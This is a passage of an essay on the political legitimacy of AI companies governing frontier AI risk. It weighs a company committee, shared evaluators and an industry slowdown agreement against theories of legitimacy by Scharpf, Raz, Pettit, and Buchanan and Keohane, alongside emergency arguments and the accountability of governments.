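Publishing documents is not enough either, because someone has to interpret them and get them to people who are able and willing to use them. Buchanan and Keohane rely on independent groups for this, each of which may have different information. Insiders do not know when someone will combine that information, which gives them a reason to behave. In AI, the information is spread among evaluators, journalists, employees, and companies whose systems an agent has attacked.

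In their view, accountability requires a standard, information about whether the institution meets it, and someone who can penalize the institution if it does not. The institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to the countries that give it the most money, which may do little for the people its decisions affect. Similarly, an AI company may answer promptly to investors and hardly at all to a farmer in Kenya whom its model might endanger. Outsiders must also be able to challenge the terms of accountability, including who can hold the institution to account.

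Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate without the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, though they do not, at least for now, require everyone affected to take part. The American president signed the White House accord, but no other democracy has formally agreed to let these six companies set standards for it.

### Where the standards disagree

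| Standard | One company's policy | Shared evaluators | Agreement to slow down | Companies' committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharpf: results | Acceptable, because it governs nobody else | Good, if companies do not control the findings | Needs protection against profiteering | Weak, because nobody outside controls it |
| Raz: better use of one's reasons | Claims no authority over others | Strong on technical questions | Plausible for members | Strong at most on technical questions |
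| All-affected principle | Acceptable on the narrower reading | Useful, but not itself a say | Outsiders need a say | Outsiders and newcomers need a say |
| Pettit: no domination | Harmless, but leaves outsiders dependent | Some help in contesting decisions | Leaves outsiders dependent | Newcomers at the mercy of rivals |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Few demands | Good, if evaluators can publish | Defensible if nothing better is feasible | Illegitimate if closed and secret |

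On a sensible reading, all of these standards allow a company to restrain itself, but the committee doesn't fully meet any of them. It could come closer fairly easily by publishing its reasons, inviting comments before it decides, giving independent members a vote and letting companies appeal. It would still need a legislature's authorization before it could claim the same standing as a central bank.

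Shared evaluators do well on legitimacy largely because they give information to people who can act on it and have no authority over anyone themselves. If cloud providers or insurers began to require their approval, the evaluators would gain much the same power as the committee and would need the same justification. Credit rating agencies changed in a similar way when American regulators gave their ratings official status.

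The main disagreement is over the agreement to slow down. It works by removing alternatives that competition would have offered everyone else, even though it looks like self-restraint because it restrains only the companies that sign it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how dangerous the alternatives are and on whether anyone with a better claim to decide is able to act.

### When there may be no time to ask

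Some people would say that good results are enough to justify authority in an emergency. On a sinking ship, a passenger who knows how to launch the lifeboats may give orders without being elected. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes "functionalist" theories that extend this thought to the state. On these theories, some ends, such as rescue from violent disorder, are so urgent that they can justify authority over people who never consented to it. If everyone had to consent, a few stubborn people could endanger everyone else.

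This argument is strong against a developer that refuses to slow down because it hopes to profit from everyone else's restraint. It is weaker against one that agrees the danger is real but objects to rivals making the rules. The second developer might offer to obey an independent regulator, which a developer trying to sabotage restraint would be unlikely to do.

A related argument is that fairness requires people who benefit from others' sacrifices to do their share, so a company that never signed the agreement would still owe some restraint if it gained from a safer world. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that if neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a loudspeaker, someone who enjoys the broadcasts does not therefore owe them a day's work. Defenders of the fairness argument reply that safety, unlike entertainment, is indispensable. That seems right, but it shows only that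 the company owes some contribution, which it might make by adopting equally strict precautions of its own.

Buchanan and Keohane accept a limited version of the emergency argument. They would tolerate an institution that failed one or two of their substantive criteria if there was no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if it was able and willing to correct its faults. An agreement among developers could meet these conditions if a dangerous model was weeks away and no government would act. The agreement would be much harder to justify after a year in which the companies had not tried to hand the decision to somebody else.

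The weak point is that the companies would largely be the ones to declare the emergency, since they hold most of the evidence. They also have interests that could bias them for or against declaring one. Confirmation of the danger by outside evaluators would make their claim far more credible, as would an agreement that ended as soon as a public authority was ready to take over.

### When private rule works

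The opposite view is that a few companies should not govern a public risk even if they do it well. The philosopher A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour's territory and then governs the people there justly. Most readers feel that the annexation is still wrong, although the people get everything good government is supposed to provide. Defenders of functionalism answer that readers feel this way because annexing states nearly always behave badly in practice. The political philosopher Anna Stilz thinks people also have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgments and priorities.

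Stilz's point applies to AI even if every developer is competent and kind. People could reasonably disagree with the executives about how much danger to accept for faster cures, which is not a technical question. Someone with a fatal illness may want to go faster, while a parent of young children may want more caution. If five executives decide, both people lose their say in a decision that affects them, even if one of them gets the outcome she wants.

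But this is a better argument for public control than for racing. Without an agreement, the same executives still choose how much risk everyone faces, only separately and under pressure from each other. Anyone who objects to private control over public risk should object to that too, and want a law that covers both agreements and racing. Until there is one, it is hard to see why outsiders would have more say in a race than in a pause.

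### Governments as they are

Comparing actual companies with ideal governments would be unfair. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democracy answers to its own people, not to everyone its decisions seriously affect. Rich democracies are also more powerful than most other countries, so requiring their consent could work against the world's poorest people. The American review of frontier models has a classified threshold and a private framework, and the same secrecy would count heavily against a committee of companies.

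The threshold model gives a rough idea of how much a government could neglect. With the invented figures used earlier, the members of the group would act at a risk of 5% and the world's public would want them to act at 0.25%. Suppose an American government counts only Americans, who bear all $100 billion of the companies' costs and a quarter of the $400 billion in lost benefits. If the harm is spread evenly across the world's population, about 4% of it, or $8 trillion, falls on Americans. The government would then act at

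($100 billion + $100 billion) ÷ $8 trillion = 2.5%.

That is half the members' threshold but ten times the public's. If Americans bore a quarter of the harm instead, the figure would be 0.4%, much closer to what the world would want. A government that listened mainly to its AI companies would do worse in either case.

Future people fare badly under both kinds of rule, since they can neither vote nor buy anything. Since 2016, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot block them. A developer's staff may care about the distant future more than most voters do. But that concern depends on who happens to work at the company, and Pettit would not want anyone to have to rely on such goodwill.

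Governments still have a stronger claim than companies to bind others, because voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and foreigners can sometimes press it through their own governments or a treaty. Companies may well know more about the danger and move faster. Those are good reasons for a government to listen to them and perhaps to let them act first, but weaker reasons to let companies decide for people who cannot correct them. Foreigners have even fewer ways to correct an American company than to correct the American government.
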